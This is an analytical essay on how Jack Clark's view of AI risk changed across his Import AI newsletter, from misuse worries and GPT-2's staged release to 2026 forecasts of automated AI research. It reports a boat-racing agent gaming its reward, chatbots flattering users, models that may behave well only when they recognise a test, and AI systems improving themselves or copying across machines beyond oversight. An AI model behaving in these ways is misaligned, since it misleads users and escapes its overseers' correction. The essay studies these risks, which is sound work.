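# How Jack Clark's view of AI risk changed across Import AI, 2016 to 2026

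## What is Import AI, and what dangers did it see in its first years?

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, then a technology journalist, sent the first issue on 1 August 2016 and has kept writing it through two changes of employer. According to his biography on the newsletter's page, he covered distributed computer systems for The Register, a technology news site, and neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, for Bloomberg. He was then policy director at the AI company OpenAI and is now a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He also writes there that the great challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people.

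Jack Clark has written Import AI for ten years, so the newsletter records how his idea of danger changed. In October 2026 he wrote that the singularity had begun, meaning a period in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up with it or predict it. Nothing in the first issues suggests this view. His early worries were mostly about misuse, where people use an AI system for bad ends such as propaganda or fraud. In December 2016, a funny story about a boat gave the newsletter its first proper example of misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended.

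Clark wrote Import AI as an outside observer for only three weeks. In *Issue 4*, of 22 August 2016, he announced that he had joined OpenAI as "Strategy and Communications Director", a job he summed up as explaining AI to the world, and that he would continue the newsletter in his spare time. So he wrote nearly every issue while working for an employer that builds the kind of system he was writing about. That gave him a reason to make AI sound important, but it also let him work with people who knew what was coming.

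### Which parts show what Clark thinks

Most of an issue consists of short summaries of new papers, and Clark adds his own comments beneath them. In 2016 these comments were unlabeled parts of each item, but by 2019 they had a fixed label, "Why this matters". He occasionally writes a longer essay. The comments and essays are the best evidence of his views, while a summary shows only that he found something worth passing on. In *Import AI 140*, from spring 2019, for example, Clark summarizes a dataset for tracking cars across 40 city cameras. In his comment, he asks why the researchers had not discussed surveillance, since police and intelligence agencies would obviously use the same methods.

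Two other parts of the newsletter can mislead readers about Clark's views. By 2019 a guest, Matthew van der Merwe, was writing a section on AI policy, which Clark edited lightly. In February of that year van der Merwe summarised a good argument, not Clark's own, that the usual split of AI risk into accidents and misuse leaves out "structural" risk. The example was railways, which may have helped bring on the First World War by making it easy to move armies across Europe, though nobody had misused them and they had not malfunctioned.

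The other part of the newsletter is fiction. It began in issue 17, in November 2016, after Clark asked readers whether they wanted something "crazy&weird", and was named Tech Tales by the end of the year. A reader wrote one of the first stories. Another, from early 2017, follows a man who hunts propaganda bots and starts to wonder whether people still control some of them. In the next issue, Clark discussed AI safety in his own voice and far more mildly, so reading the story as a forecast would badly misrepresent his views. By 2019 the stories ended with a list headed "Things that inspired this story", which shows what was on his mind but not what he thought likely.

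### Hope and misuse in 2016

Clark wrote most warmly about medicine. In issue 4 he wrote that AI would make healthcare "much, much better" and pointed to a Stanford system that judged tissue samples for cancer by nearly 10,000 traits, where a human pathologist might use several hundred. Researchers in Uganda had used a single neural network design to find malaria in blood, tuberculosis in sputum and parasite eggs in stool. In issues 7 and 8 he covered Bay Labs, a start-up that was trying out a small ultrasound device in Kenya, with software to spot rheumatic heart disease. Medical staff there scanned 1,200 children in four days and found 48 with that disease or a congenital heart condition. Clark repeated, with little questioning, the company's own claim that local staff could use the prototype within minutes.

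He was just as frank about what the technology couldn't do. In *Issue 8*, under the heading "What can't AI do? Lots!", Clark wrote that existing systems could cut the power use of data centres or sort images, but "can't really act independently of us in interesting ways". That November, a venture capitalist offered to bet that AI would soon write articles and screenplays that nobody could tell from human work. In *Issue 16*, Clark thought this unlikely in the short or medium term, because language remained one of the great unsolved problems. A little over two years later, his employer was worrying about a program that could write misleading news.

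As early as issue 10, Clark recommended an "excellent" lecture by Nando de Freitas of the AI laboratory DeepMind on software that learns to design parts of other AI systems. Clark explained that good researchers relied on intuition to arrange a neural network, and that the next generation of software would copy some of that intuition. He mentioned no danger. In early 2017 he played the idea down with a professors' joke that the method that works for really hard problems is "grad student descent", which means setting graduate students on them. The name is a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of training a network.

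Import AI covered risks from its first issue. In *Issue 1*, Clark (2016) linked to a paper on software that had learned from ordinary text the analogy that man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. He joked that blaming the data for such bias was the new "the dog ate my homework". Issue 4 covered faked video. Researchers had shown a program that maps one person's expressions onto another's face, and Clark expected "new forms of propaganda, art and, of course, memes".

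In issue 7, Clark turned to cloned voices. DeepMind had found a better way to generate speech, and he imagined propagandists making a clip of Barack Obama calling for a universal basic income, or of another leader declaring war. The obstacle was that the method needed a lot of computation, with 16,000 data points to process for every second of sound, but he expected better software and hardware to solve this. In December 2016, he bet that fake pictures would dominate the world alongside fake written news by December 2017, with video next. He was right about the trend, but the date looks too early, since OpenAI was still writing about synthetic media as a threat to prepare for in February 2019.

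Clark also worried about how governments might use AI. When Britain passed a law making internet providers keep a year of everyone's browsing records, he called the possible uses of machine learning on that data "vast and disquieting". A paper claimed to detect criminals from photographs of their faces, and he dismissed it as "modern phrenology". Some readers objected that the experiment was worth running. He printed their objection and replied that he would want the paper to discuss the ethics far more. In 2017 he reported in *Import AI Newsletter 39* on cameras in Shenzhen that recognised jaywalkers and put their pictures on public display.

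Clark also wrote often about job losses. But he mostly joked about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In issue 1, he mentioned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how people might control such a system, only to say that its greatest achievement was inventing the phrase "Vingean Reflection".

### The boat race and the first writing on safety

In December 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, a colleague who later co-founded Anthropic with him, wrote a short post for their employer, OpenAI, titled *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. It describes what is still one of the plainest examples of misalignment. The example involves reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the "agent") by trial and error. The agent acts, gets a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more reward.

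OpenAI was training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. The researchers used the game's score as the agent's reward, but CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race.

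Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle there, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The agent did exactly what the reward encouraged, so the mistake was in the researchers' choice of reward, not in the software. Clark and Amodei concluded that it is often difficult or impossible to write down everything we want from an agent, so developers reward something easy to measure, and occasionally an agent can earn that reward without doing what they want. Amodei had already worked on the wider problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five research problems related to accidents, defined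 as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. The paper named a wrong objective as one of the main causes.

The post also proposed three remedies. An agent could copy human players, almost all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could learn the usual goal of a race from many similar games. Clark and Amodei warned that this last approach could fail, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much, even where the stakes are higher.

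The agent in the video game had no notion of a race, so it wasn't defying anybody, and anyone watching the screen could see the fault. The case still establishes that misalignment requires neither malice nor great intelligence. DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to show how rewards given along the way can change which strategy earns the most reward.

Clark introduced the post in issue 22 with an imaginary argument about how to clean a room, between an astronaut and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two issues later he passed on a comparison he had heard in conversation, that AI researchers are like people who write tax law and AI systems are like the multinational companies that look for ways around it. In January 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar in California where researchers drew up 23 principles for developing AI.

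The newsletter's longest discussion of safety in its first half-year came in February 2017, when Clark described a disagreement about the dangers of AI in *Issue 29*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, feared that the world would ignore the problem until AI had its own Chernobyl. Andrew Ng, who then led AI at the Chinese company Baidu, saw a cycle of hype in which talk of "evil AI" brings in money that pays for more such talk. He thought this talk distracted people from job losses. Yann LeCun of Facebook did not expect AI to threaten humanity's existence, because people clever enough to build a superhuman machine would probably not be stupid enough to give it unlimited power.

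Clark himself was cautious, and gave no opinion on whether Russell's disaster was likely. He wrote that the subject was so "visceral" that people reacted with emotion and never looked at the research. He meant modest engineering work, such as protecting systems from inputs designed to fool them, or making sure that a cleaning robot doesn't vandalise a home to get it tidy. He called these "reasonable avenues of research" and told readers to make up their own minds.

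Misuse remained the bigger subject. In February 2018 Clark and Amodei were among the 26 co-authors of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed digital, physical and political security threats. According to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), the 100-page report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford, and its authors came from 14 institutions. One of its four recommendations was that researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on and what norms they follow, and should warn the people affected when they can foresee a harmful use. A year later OpenAI tried something similar with one of its own models.

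### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model: a program that learns to predict the next word in a text and can therefore write its own. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark wrote with six others, described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and more than ten times the data. Researchers use the term "scaling" for making AI systems more capable in this way, by training larger models with more data and computation. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs in many styles, but it was unreliable. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

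OpenAI held back the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version. The post named four misuses that worried the company:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of people online
- abusive or faked posts on social media, produced automatically
- spam and phishing, also automated

All of these are things a person would do with the model. In the post, OpenAI raised no concern that GPT-2 might pursue goals of its own. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected other groups to be able to build the same thing. It hoped to gain time for a discussion.

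Readers of Import AI learned little about the reasoning. Issue 134 carried a short item that repeated the opening of OpenAI's announcement and noted that a "fairly significant and robust discussion" had followed. Clark added that several days in the argument had given him more sympathy for people who say Twitter is bad for their mental health. He revealed more elsewhere in the issue, when he discussed a collection of artificial speech that Google had released to help people build detectors for fake audio. He doubted that the race between better fakes and better detectors would stabilize. If he was right, detection alone could not make a model like GPT-2 safe to publish.

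Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) the day after the announcement. He reported two complaints from academics who work on language: that the model was nothing special, and that the secrecy was a way to get publicity. He rejected the first because showing the public what is possible matters even when the method is old. He found the second harder to judge. He estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000, including trial and error, so withholding the model would give people a couple of months to prepare but would not stop the most dangerous user he could think of, a foreign government trying to sway an election. It would, however, stop small groups that might use the same tool to build defences. On whether OpenAI should release the model, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

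Others were more certain. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that holding GPT-2 back was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. The magazine then published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common belief that access to AI is good in itself. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision, even when they didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky.

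In May 2019 OpenAI turned the decision into a procedure it called staged release, in which it would publish smaller versions of a model first and watch for harm before releasing the full version. It released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train a model as capable, and gave the two larger ones to selected partners who were studying the risks. Outsiders were copying the work. According to CSET, an independent researcher named Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and to other researchers.

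OpenAI published the next larger version of GPT-2 in August and the full model in November, nine months after saying the full model was too risky to release. Clark returned to the decision in 2024. By then, anyone could train a model of that class for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

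## Why did Clark grow warier of AI, and of AI regulation, between 2020 and 2024?

Between 2020 and 2024, Clark became more worried about what larger models could do and who would control them, but less sure that governments should act on such worries. Both changes came from writing repeatedly about AI systems that spread far beyond the people who had built them.

### From GPT-3 to Anthropic

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Clark co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 scored well on SuperGLUE, a difficult set of language tests, without being trained specifically for them. The researchers just put the test problems into the text they gave the finished model.

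In *Import AI 215* (2020), Clark covered a team in Munich that had outscored GPT-3 by 74.0 to 71.8 on the same tests, using a system about a thousandth of its size. He commented that a very large model shows what is possible, which gives other researchers a reason to look for a more efficient way to do it. He added that the small system could do fewer other things. The issue also has an item, written by van der Merwe rather than Clark, on the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple neural networks could reach general intelligence through size alone.

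Three months earlier, in *Import AI 201* (2020), Clark had said he often wrote about the question "Can we control technology?" He thought the usual answer was that some people can hold back but others won't. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had just limited their sales of face recognition, and he wondered which companies would take their place. He also described YOLO, a free program that detects objects in images. Its creator, Joseph Redmon, had stopped working on it over worries about how people would use it. Within months another developer published version 4, and then someone else published a version 5. Redmon's restraint had hardly slowed the software's development, and Clark made much the same point about GPT-2 four years later.

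Clark told readers in *Import AI 230* (2021) that he had left OpenAI "to work on something new with some colleagues". He gave no reason, so the announcement isn't evidence that he left because he feared AI. OpenAI's statement about Dario Amodei's departure, which a reader quoted in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, said Amodei's group would probably focus less on products and more on research. Clifford reported in *TiB 167* that their company, Anthropic, launched in May 2021 with $124 million. Piper (2021) wrote in *Future perfect newsletter* that it aimed to build tools to understand AI systems and make them safer and more reliable.

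### Who controls the largest models?

By 2023 Clark was openly uneasy about companies like the one he had helped found. In *Import AI 316* (2023), he wrote about MusicLM, a Google system that turns written descriptions into music. He found the results astounding, but Google had no plans to release the system. "The 21st century is being delayed," he wrote. He complained that corporations build incredible things and then decide that the questions raised by their work are too risky to tackle, such as whether a music machine would enrich culture or only repackage it. He wondered how AI would look if publicly funded research groups built it.

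Clark was complaining about a company holding a model back, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. He objected to a few people in a private company making that decision.

The following week he turned to scaling laws, formulas that developers use to estimate how well a model will perform from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. In *Import AI 317* (2023), Clark wrote that these laws had made AI development more predictable and large training runs less risky. He expected a boom in reinforcement learning, where researchers had just found similar patterns. But estimates of overall performance don't show which specific abilities a model will have. In March he described Google's PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots that could reason about several images at once, although it had been trained only on single images. In *Import AI 320*, Clark said that such systems represented the "thrilling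 and vaguely terrifying state of AI in 2023".

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) wrote that it had a capability overhang, meaning abilities that a released model already has but nobody has yet discovered. Neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, and people would find out together over months and years, so nobody knew the full extent of its possible misuses or harms either. This is a serious problem for staged release, because developers who watch a model for harm can only see the uses people have found so far. Clark did not measure the overhang, though he pointed to GPT-3 as an earlier case.

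Clark was more interested in GPT-4 as "a political artifact". He compared it to an oil refinery owned by one of the great early oil companies, and he expected a political backlash like the one those companies had faced. In the same issue he discussed a calculation by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister, that one private laboratory in California was using at least 25 times the computing capacity of the entire British state to train a single model. Under the heading "twilight of democracy", Clark wrote that when groups outside government build up hard political power, the result is either a messy revolution or "a wild overreaction by the state".

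Smaller models were meanwhile spreading beyond anyone's control. The weights of Facebook's LLaMA models, the numbers needed to run them, had leaked online, and one programmer got two of the models working on a laptop. Clark called this a "lab leak" and thought that regulators had basically lost once a model could run on a laptop. A week or so later, he reported that Stanford researchers had spent about $600 to turn a LLaMA model into Alpaca, which did about as well as a much larger OpenAI model in a blind comparison. Image generators were also getting cheaper to train. Stable Diffusion cost around $300,000 to train in mid-2022. Clark reported in *Import AI 328* (2023) that by May 2023 a start-up could do it for under $50,000.

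Clark had two conflicting worries. A few companies owned the strongest models, but anybody could get models a step or two behind. He had noted in January that AI policy becomes much easier if a few rich companies dominate, and close to impossible if anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars can train a useful model.

Voice cloning showed him what the second situation could look like. In 2016 he had imagined propagandists using cloned voices. More than six years later, the start-up ElevenLabs offered a free service that could copy a voice from a minute of audio, and anonymous users used it to make malicious recordings. Clark reported, under the heading "why we can't have nice things", that the company had responded by introducing a paid tier.

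### The GPT-2 essay of June 2024

On 3 June 2024 Clark returned to the GPT-2 decision in a long essay, "GPT2, Five Years On", in *Import AI 375* (2024). Every misuse OpenAI had predicted had happened, he wrote, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and so far with less effect than he had expected. "The internet still has integrity," he wrote. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been to churn out low-grade text for money, which OpenAI had not predicted.

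OpenAI also misjudged who would misuse its model. Clark and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with it, but very few organisations have as much skill and money as OpenAI. Misuse grew when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for ordinary people to use.

Clark concluded from this that people who understand a technology can often foresee its uses, but have a poor record of predicting when those uses will arrive, on what scale, and how bad they will be. He considered this "a big problem" when they use such forecasts to justify policy today. He also thought OpenAI had offered too little evidence. It had compared machine-written news with real news, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

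Clark also argued that OpenAI's caution had backfired. Other groups built models of the same class as GPT-2, including OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL. He suspected that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because people wanted to prove the company wrong.

Clark concluded that even a successful attempt to hold the technology back would not have lasted, because nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper as fast as this one did. He started from a public guess that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, and doubled it to $100,000 to be careful. He put the cost of training it in 2024 at $250, and doubled that to $500. With or without the doubling, the cost had fallen 200-fold in five years.

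Clark's advice for policy was that "a little goes a long way". He now preferred a couple of ideas that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one particular future. He was also worried about power. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, meaning that governments rarely give back the powers they receive, so whatever people grant them today is the least they will have tomorrow. He therefore found himself "increasingly at odds" with several proposals:

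- requiring a license to develop AI
- making it harder and more expensive to release large open models
- halting AI development worldwide for a time
- creating new government bodies whose rules companies must satisfy before deploying a system

Clark cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because it seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He granted that the proposals had merits and dealt with hard problems. But he thought people who were nearly certain that AI would destroy humanity could come to justify anything, and that they didn't see how unreasonable they sounded to everyone else or how many opponents they were creating. This was quite a change for Clark, whom Willison described the same day as an early proponent of government regulation of large training runs.

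Clark was still confident that OpenAI had been right in 2019 to recommend that governments monitor AI's effects and measure how its abilities progress. Many arguments about AI policy depend on how fast particular abilities will improve, so having more people measure them is useful whoever turns out to be right. Clark had spent much of the time since then on this work, including by lobbying for more money for NIST, the US government's standards institute, and arguing for outside testing of AI systems.

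Clark still took the danger seriously. In the issue's next item, he replied to Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who had called fears about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task) a set of fallacies. Mueller argued that machines don't evolve, and that people would have time to notice a problem and correct it. Clark answered that AI systems might one day create other AI systems and improve themselves too fast for people to oversee. He wrote that nothing about the technology rules this out, "as crazy as it sounds". Mueller also argued that a dangerous AI would need a body. Clark replied that it could copy itself across many computers and machines, and that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged physical equipment, was already a little like this.

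### How good is the argument?

Clark's essay rests mainly on the case of GPT-2, which did little harm. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so its record is poor evidence of what a much stronger system would do. Forecasts can also err in either direction. In 2016 Clark doubted that AI would soon write articles that could pass for human work, but it did so sooner than he expected. If nobody can predict when such advances will come, a government that waits for firm evidence may act too late.

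Clark had also been more favorable to forecasting a year earlier. In March 2023 he defended predictions that start from a specific research advance and the incentives around it, because other people can check them. In the same issue he guessed that someone would use LLaMA to build a copy of ChatGPT within a couple of months, and in the next issue he wrote about Alpaca, which was built on LLaMA. His short-range forecasts about what engineers would build seem to have been much better than OpenAI's forecasts about harm. This supports his advice to be humble about predicting harm, but it doesn't support distrusting prediction in general.

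If OpenAI had published GPT-2 at once, nobody would have needed to copy it, but more people would have had the model. The argument about copies works only if the backlash also made developers keener to publish later and more dangerous systems, and Clark gave no evidence for that.

The cost argument is better, but it applies to old models, and regulators in 2024 were mostly interested in the newest and largest ones. That spring Clark had estimated the cost of training a model big enough to trigger reporting rules at $7 million for the European threshold and $70 million for the American one, far more than GPT-2 had ever cost. If prices fell as fast as they had for GPT-2, the $70 million model would still cost $350,000 five years later. A rule could therefore keep the technology scarce for a few years, which might matter a great deal if people used the time to prepare. Clark was surely right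 that it couldn't do so forever.

Clark's claim about the ratchet was too strong, because he said he could "guarantee" that power would not come back. The American reporting rule came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, less than eight months after the essay. Revoking an order is easier than abolishing an agency, so the nuclear example may still hold.

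The biggest qualification comes from Clark himself, who wrote in the essay that "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions" if AI continues to improve with scale as he and his colleagues expected. He wasn't sure that anyone had properly considered how much freedom would be lost if the forecasts were right, or how much opportunity would be lost if they were wrong. So he objected to acting early but didn't say when it would be time to act.

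The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Clark had teased in his first issue, wanted governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Clark worried in his essay about sounding unreasonable, while the institute, though not replying to him, took nearly the opposite view of persuasion. It argued that a milder message would fail, because lawmakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. Clark discussed this strategy two issues after his essay. He did not adopt it, but he praised the institute for reaching a coherent position after decades of thought, and said that he was often confused or unsure in public because he saw so much overconfidence elsewhere in AI policy. He returned to the problem in 2025 in *Import AI 410*, in the essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult".

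His doubts about control lasted through 2024. In August he considered "Chips for Peace", in which his former colleague Cullen O'Keefe proposed that leading countries regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits of safe AI with other states, and stop outsiders from undercutting the deal. Clark liked the direction but objected that a country that thinks AI will decide the fate of nations won't be comfortable importing a safe version while someone else controls the means of making it. In December, in *Import AI 393* (2024), he reported that the start-up Prime Intellect had trained a model on computers in several countries, which weakened the assumption that the strongest AI will always come from a few big computing centers. The model had 10 billion parameters, though, far fewer than GPT-3 had four years earlier.

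Clark remained wary of the models themselves. In *Import AI 382*, also from August, he covered a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments about as well as human forecasters or better. Some of those results had not been public when GPT-4 was trained. He told readers that these models were not simple tools but "vast minds casting a shadow onto us". In the same issue, he reported new results from METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, showing that the best models could now manage some tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. Models from earlier that year had mostly managed only tasks that take about ten.

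## Why did he begin to write of fear and to give dates in 2025 and 2026?

In June 2024 Clark warned that experts are bad at predicting when a technology will do harm. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model that December prompted him to make predictions again, this time about the speed of AI progress. Until then, language models had improved mostly through scaling. o3 also used much more computation after training, because it wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

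In issue 395 of Import AI (2024), Clark reported that o3 scored 88 percent on GPQA, a hard science test, and ranked as the 175th best competitive programmer on the site Codeforces. It got 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2 percent. Clark granted that recent press reports of scaling "hitting a wall" were true in a narrow sense, since larger models were gaining less on hard tests than earlier ones had. But developers could now scale up both training and reasoning, and he expected the gains to add together. He thought "basically no one" was allowing for how drastic the progress would be. His one caveat was that the best-scoring version of o3 used 170 times as much computation as the low-scoring one.

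In March 2025 Clark promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year, especially about how fast powerful systems were arriving. He told Politico he expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. Willison quoted both statements on his weblog in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark* (2025). He wrote that he usually ignores this kind of talk from AI companies but took Clark more seriously because of the newsletter.

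The date wasn't Clark's alone. Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan on 6 March, and in its summary of them Anthropic gave the same forecast, which it credited to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It concerned "powerful AI", a system with four properties:

- it matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- it can use every interface that a person doing digital work can use
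- it can work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for help when it needs to
- it can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

This list includes neither danger from such a system nor an ability to build a better one. Clark didn't yet expect it to transform the economy either. Later that month he recorded *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in which he was "relatively bearish" about AI-driven growth.

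His tone on misalignment was changing too. In a newsletter item about a DeepMind paper, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted in April, he imagined Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problem of the "car as an adversary". Asked to explain, Ford says it can't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people. The joke works because AI companies do publish statements like this about their own products.

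### The speech on optimism and fear

Clark dropped the joking tone on 13 October 2025, when he published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). He called himself a "true technology optimist", by which he meant someone who thinks people can build artificial general intelligence, perhaps soon, and that it will be powerful and confusing, whereas a pessimist thinks it is impossible. Somebody could be an optimist in this unusual sense and still expect a catastrophe. Clark added that he was hopeful about making the systems work with people and for them, though success wasn't certain.

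His main evidence was a decade of watching AI systems gain new abilities whenever developers used more computation. He saw no technical obstacle ahead. He also pointed to the tens of billions of dollars that the leading companies had spent on training infrastructure that year, and the hundreds of billions he expected them to spend the next. The spending shows that the companies believe the forecast, but not that it is correct.

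He was also "deeply afraid". As AI systems get smarter, he said, they develop more complicated goals, and they behave strangely when those goals don't quite fit what people want. He described a friend who has manic episodes and announces he is moving to Antarctica. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a chatbot might tell him he's absolutely right. Clark saw no real difference between that chatbot and the boat from 2016, since both were optimizing an imperfect reward.

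The same issue covered a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that supports part of this. The 11 AI models tested endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. When a crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models told users they weren't at fault 51 percent of the time. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings could easily make the problem worse. This is good evidence that developers are still rewarding the wrong thing, but flattery doesn't show that a system has dangerous plans of its own.

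Another reason for fear was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had launched the month before. The company's own report on the model recorded a jump in situational awareness, meaning behaviour suggesting that a model recognises what it is and what situation it is in, such as being tested. Clark compared this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. Situational awareness is also a practical problem, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test.

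An audience member asked whether Clark's argument needed the models to be truly conscious. He answered that this was "not load-bearing at all". Whether a model is self-aware or only acts like a person, its makers can't fully explain or predict what is going on inside it, and he found that frightening enough. This is a sensible position, and most of the speech is consistent with it. But in one passage Clark said that the system now helping to design its successor is "increasingly self-aware" and will therefore surely start to think about how it would like to be designed. That step seems to need more than an imitation of self-awareness. He admitted that no system was thinking about this yet, and said only that he couldn't rule it out.

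His last fear, that AI would design its successors, came to dominate his writing in 2026. He wrote that AI had been useless for AI development a few years earlier, had then slightly sped up programmers, and by late 2025 was improving "bits of the next AI" with growing independence.

Clark told his audience that they were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature" and not a predictable machine. Six months earlier, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued against this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They saw AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they objected to treating it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They didn't think AI was trivial, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

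Much of Clark's evidence fits their view as well as his. Engineers noticed what the boat was doing and knew several ways to fix it, and researchers can measure flattery and train against it. A machine can behave in surprising ways without being a creature. The two sides differ more over what happens when AI does most of the work of building and checking AI, because people would then have fewer chances to notice a fault. So a lot depends on whether AI is about to take over most of that work.

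### The forecast of May 2026

In *Import AI 455*, on 4 May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent or better chance that automated AI research would arrive by the end of 2028. He meant an AI system able to build its own successor with no human involved. He put the chance at 30 percent for 2027 and did not expect such a system in 2026, though he thought a model well behind the best ones might train its successor within a year or two as a demonstration. He called his view "reluctant" and wrote that he didn't know how to wrap his head around it.

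This is a different event from the arrival of powerful AI. A system could do Nobel-level work in biology while people still ran the lab that trained it, or train its successor despite being bad at biology.

Clark based the forecast on public information, mostly test results.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Result in Clark's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real faults in public software projects | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
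| METR time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | about 30 seconds (2022) | about 12 hours |
| CORE-Bench | Run the code behind a research paper and answer questions about the results | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% |
| PostTrainBench | Improve a small language model by training it further | none given | 25–28%, against 51% for human researchers |
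| Anthropic's speed test | Make a program that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster |

The METR figure rose about 1,440-fold in four years. Clark argued that many of an AI researcher's daily tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours and are therefore now within reach of AI systems. On Anthropic's speed test, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. He also described agents that supervise other agents, and an experiment in which a team of Anthropic's agents beat the company's baseline on a safety research problem. However, a person had chosen the direction, and the method didn't yet carry over to a full-size model.

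Clark wrote that every such test has flaws and that he relied on the overall trend. That's reasonable if the flaws differ from test to test, but several of these tests share one. They measure work that a computer can score, which is the easiest kind to train a model on. Clark admitted that this was true of the code that runs AI software efficiently on chips. A model with a 12-hour time horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is a serious problem if nobody is there to notice the failures. On PostTrainBench, the models got about half as far as skilled researchers at leading companies.

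The 60 percent figure is Clark's judgment, not a calculation from these scores. If the chance is 30 percent by the end of 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, then a person who reaches 2028 without seeing automated AI research should put the chance for that year at 30 in 70, or about 43 percent, though Clark didn't spell this out. He did say that if his forecast turns out wrong, the current methods have some fundamental deficiency and people will have to invent something new. It may be hard to tell whether he was right, because his forecast is about what a system is able to do, and a company could have such a system and still keep people involved.

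### From engineering to research

Clark thought AI could already automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He was less sure about research. He asked whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and thought it was mostly like Lego. Occasionally an idea changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and enlarging it again. He argued that an AI system without much imagination could do that work, and so could improve itself, though more slowly.

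Clark looked for signs of imagination in AI and found few. Mathematicians had used a Google system on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. Clark also recalled Move 37, the unexpected move by DeepMind's Go program in 2016. Nothing more impressive had replaced it in ten years, and he counted that slightly against his own forecast.

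According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, the AI researcher Herbie Bradley expected models to take over the work of junior researchers but not the judgment of senior ones, who have to find a gap in the field and plan a series of breakthroughs to fill it.

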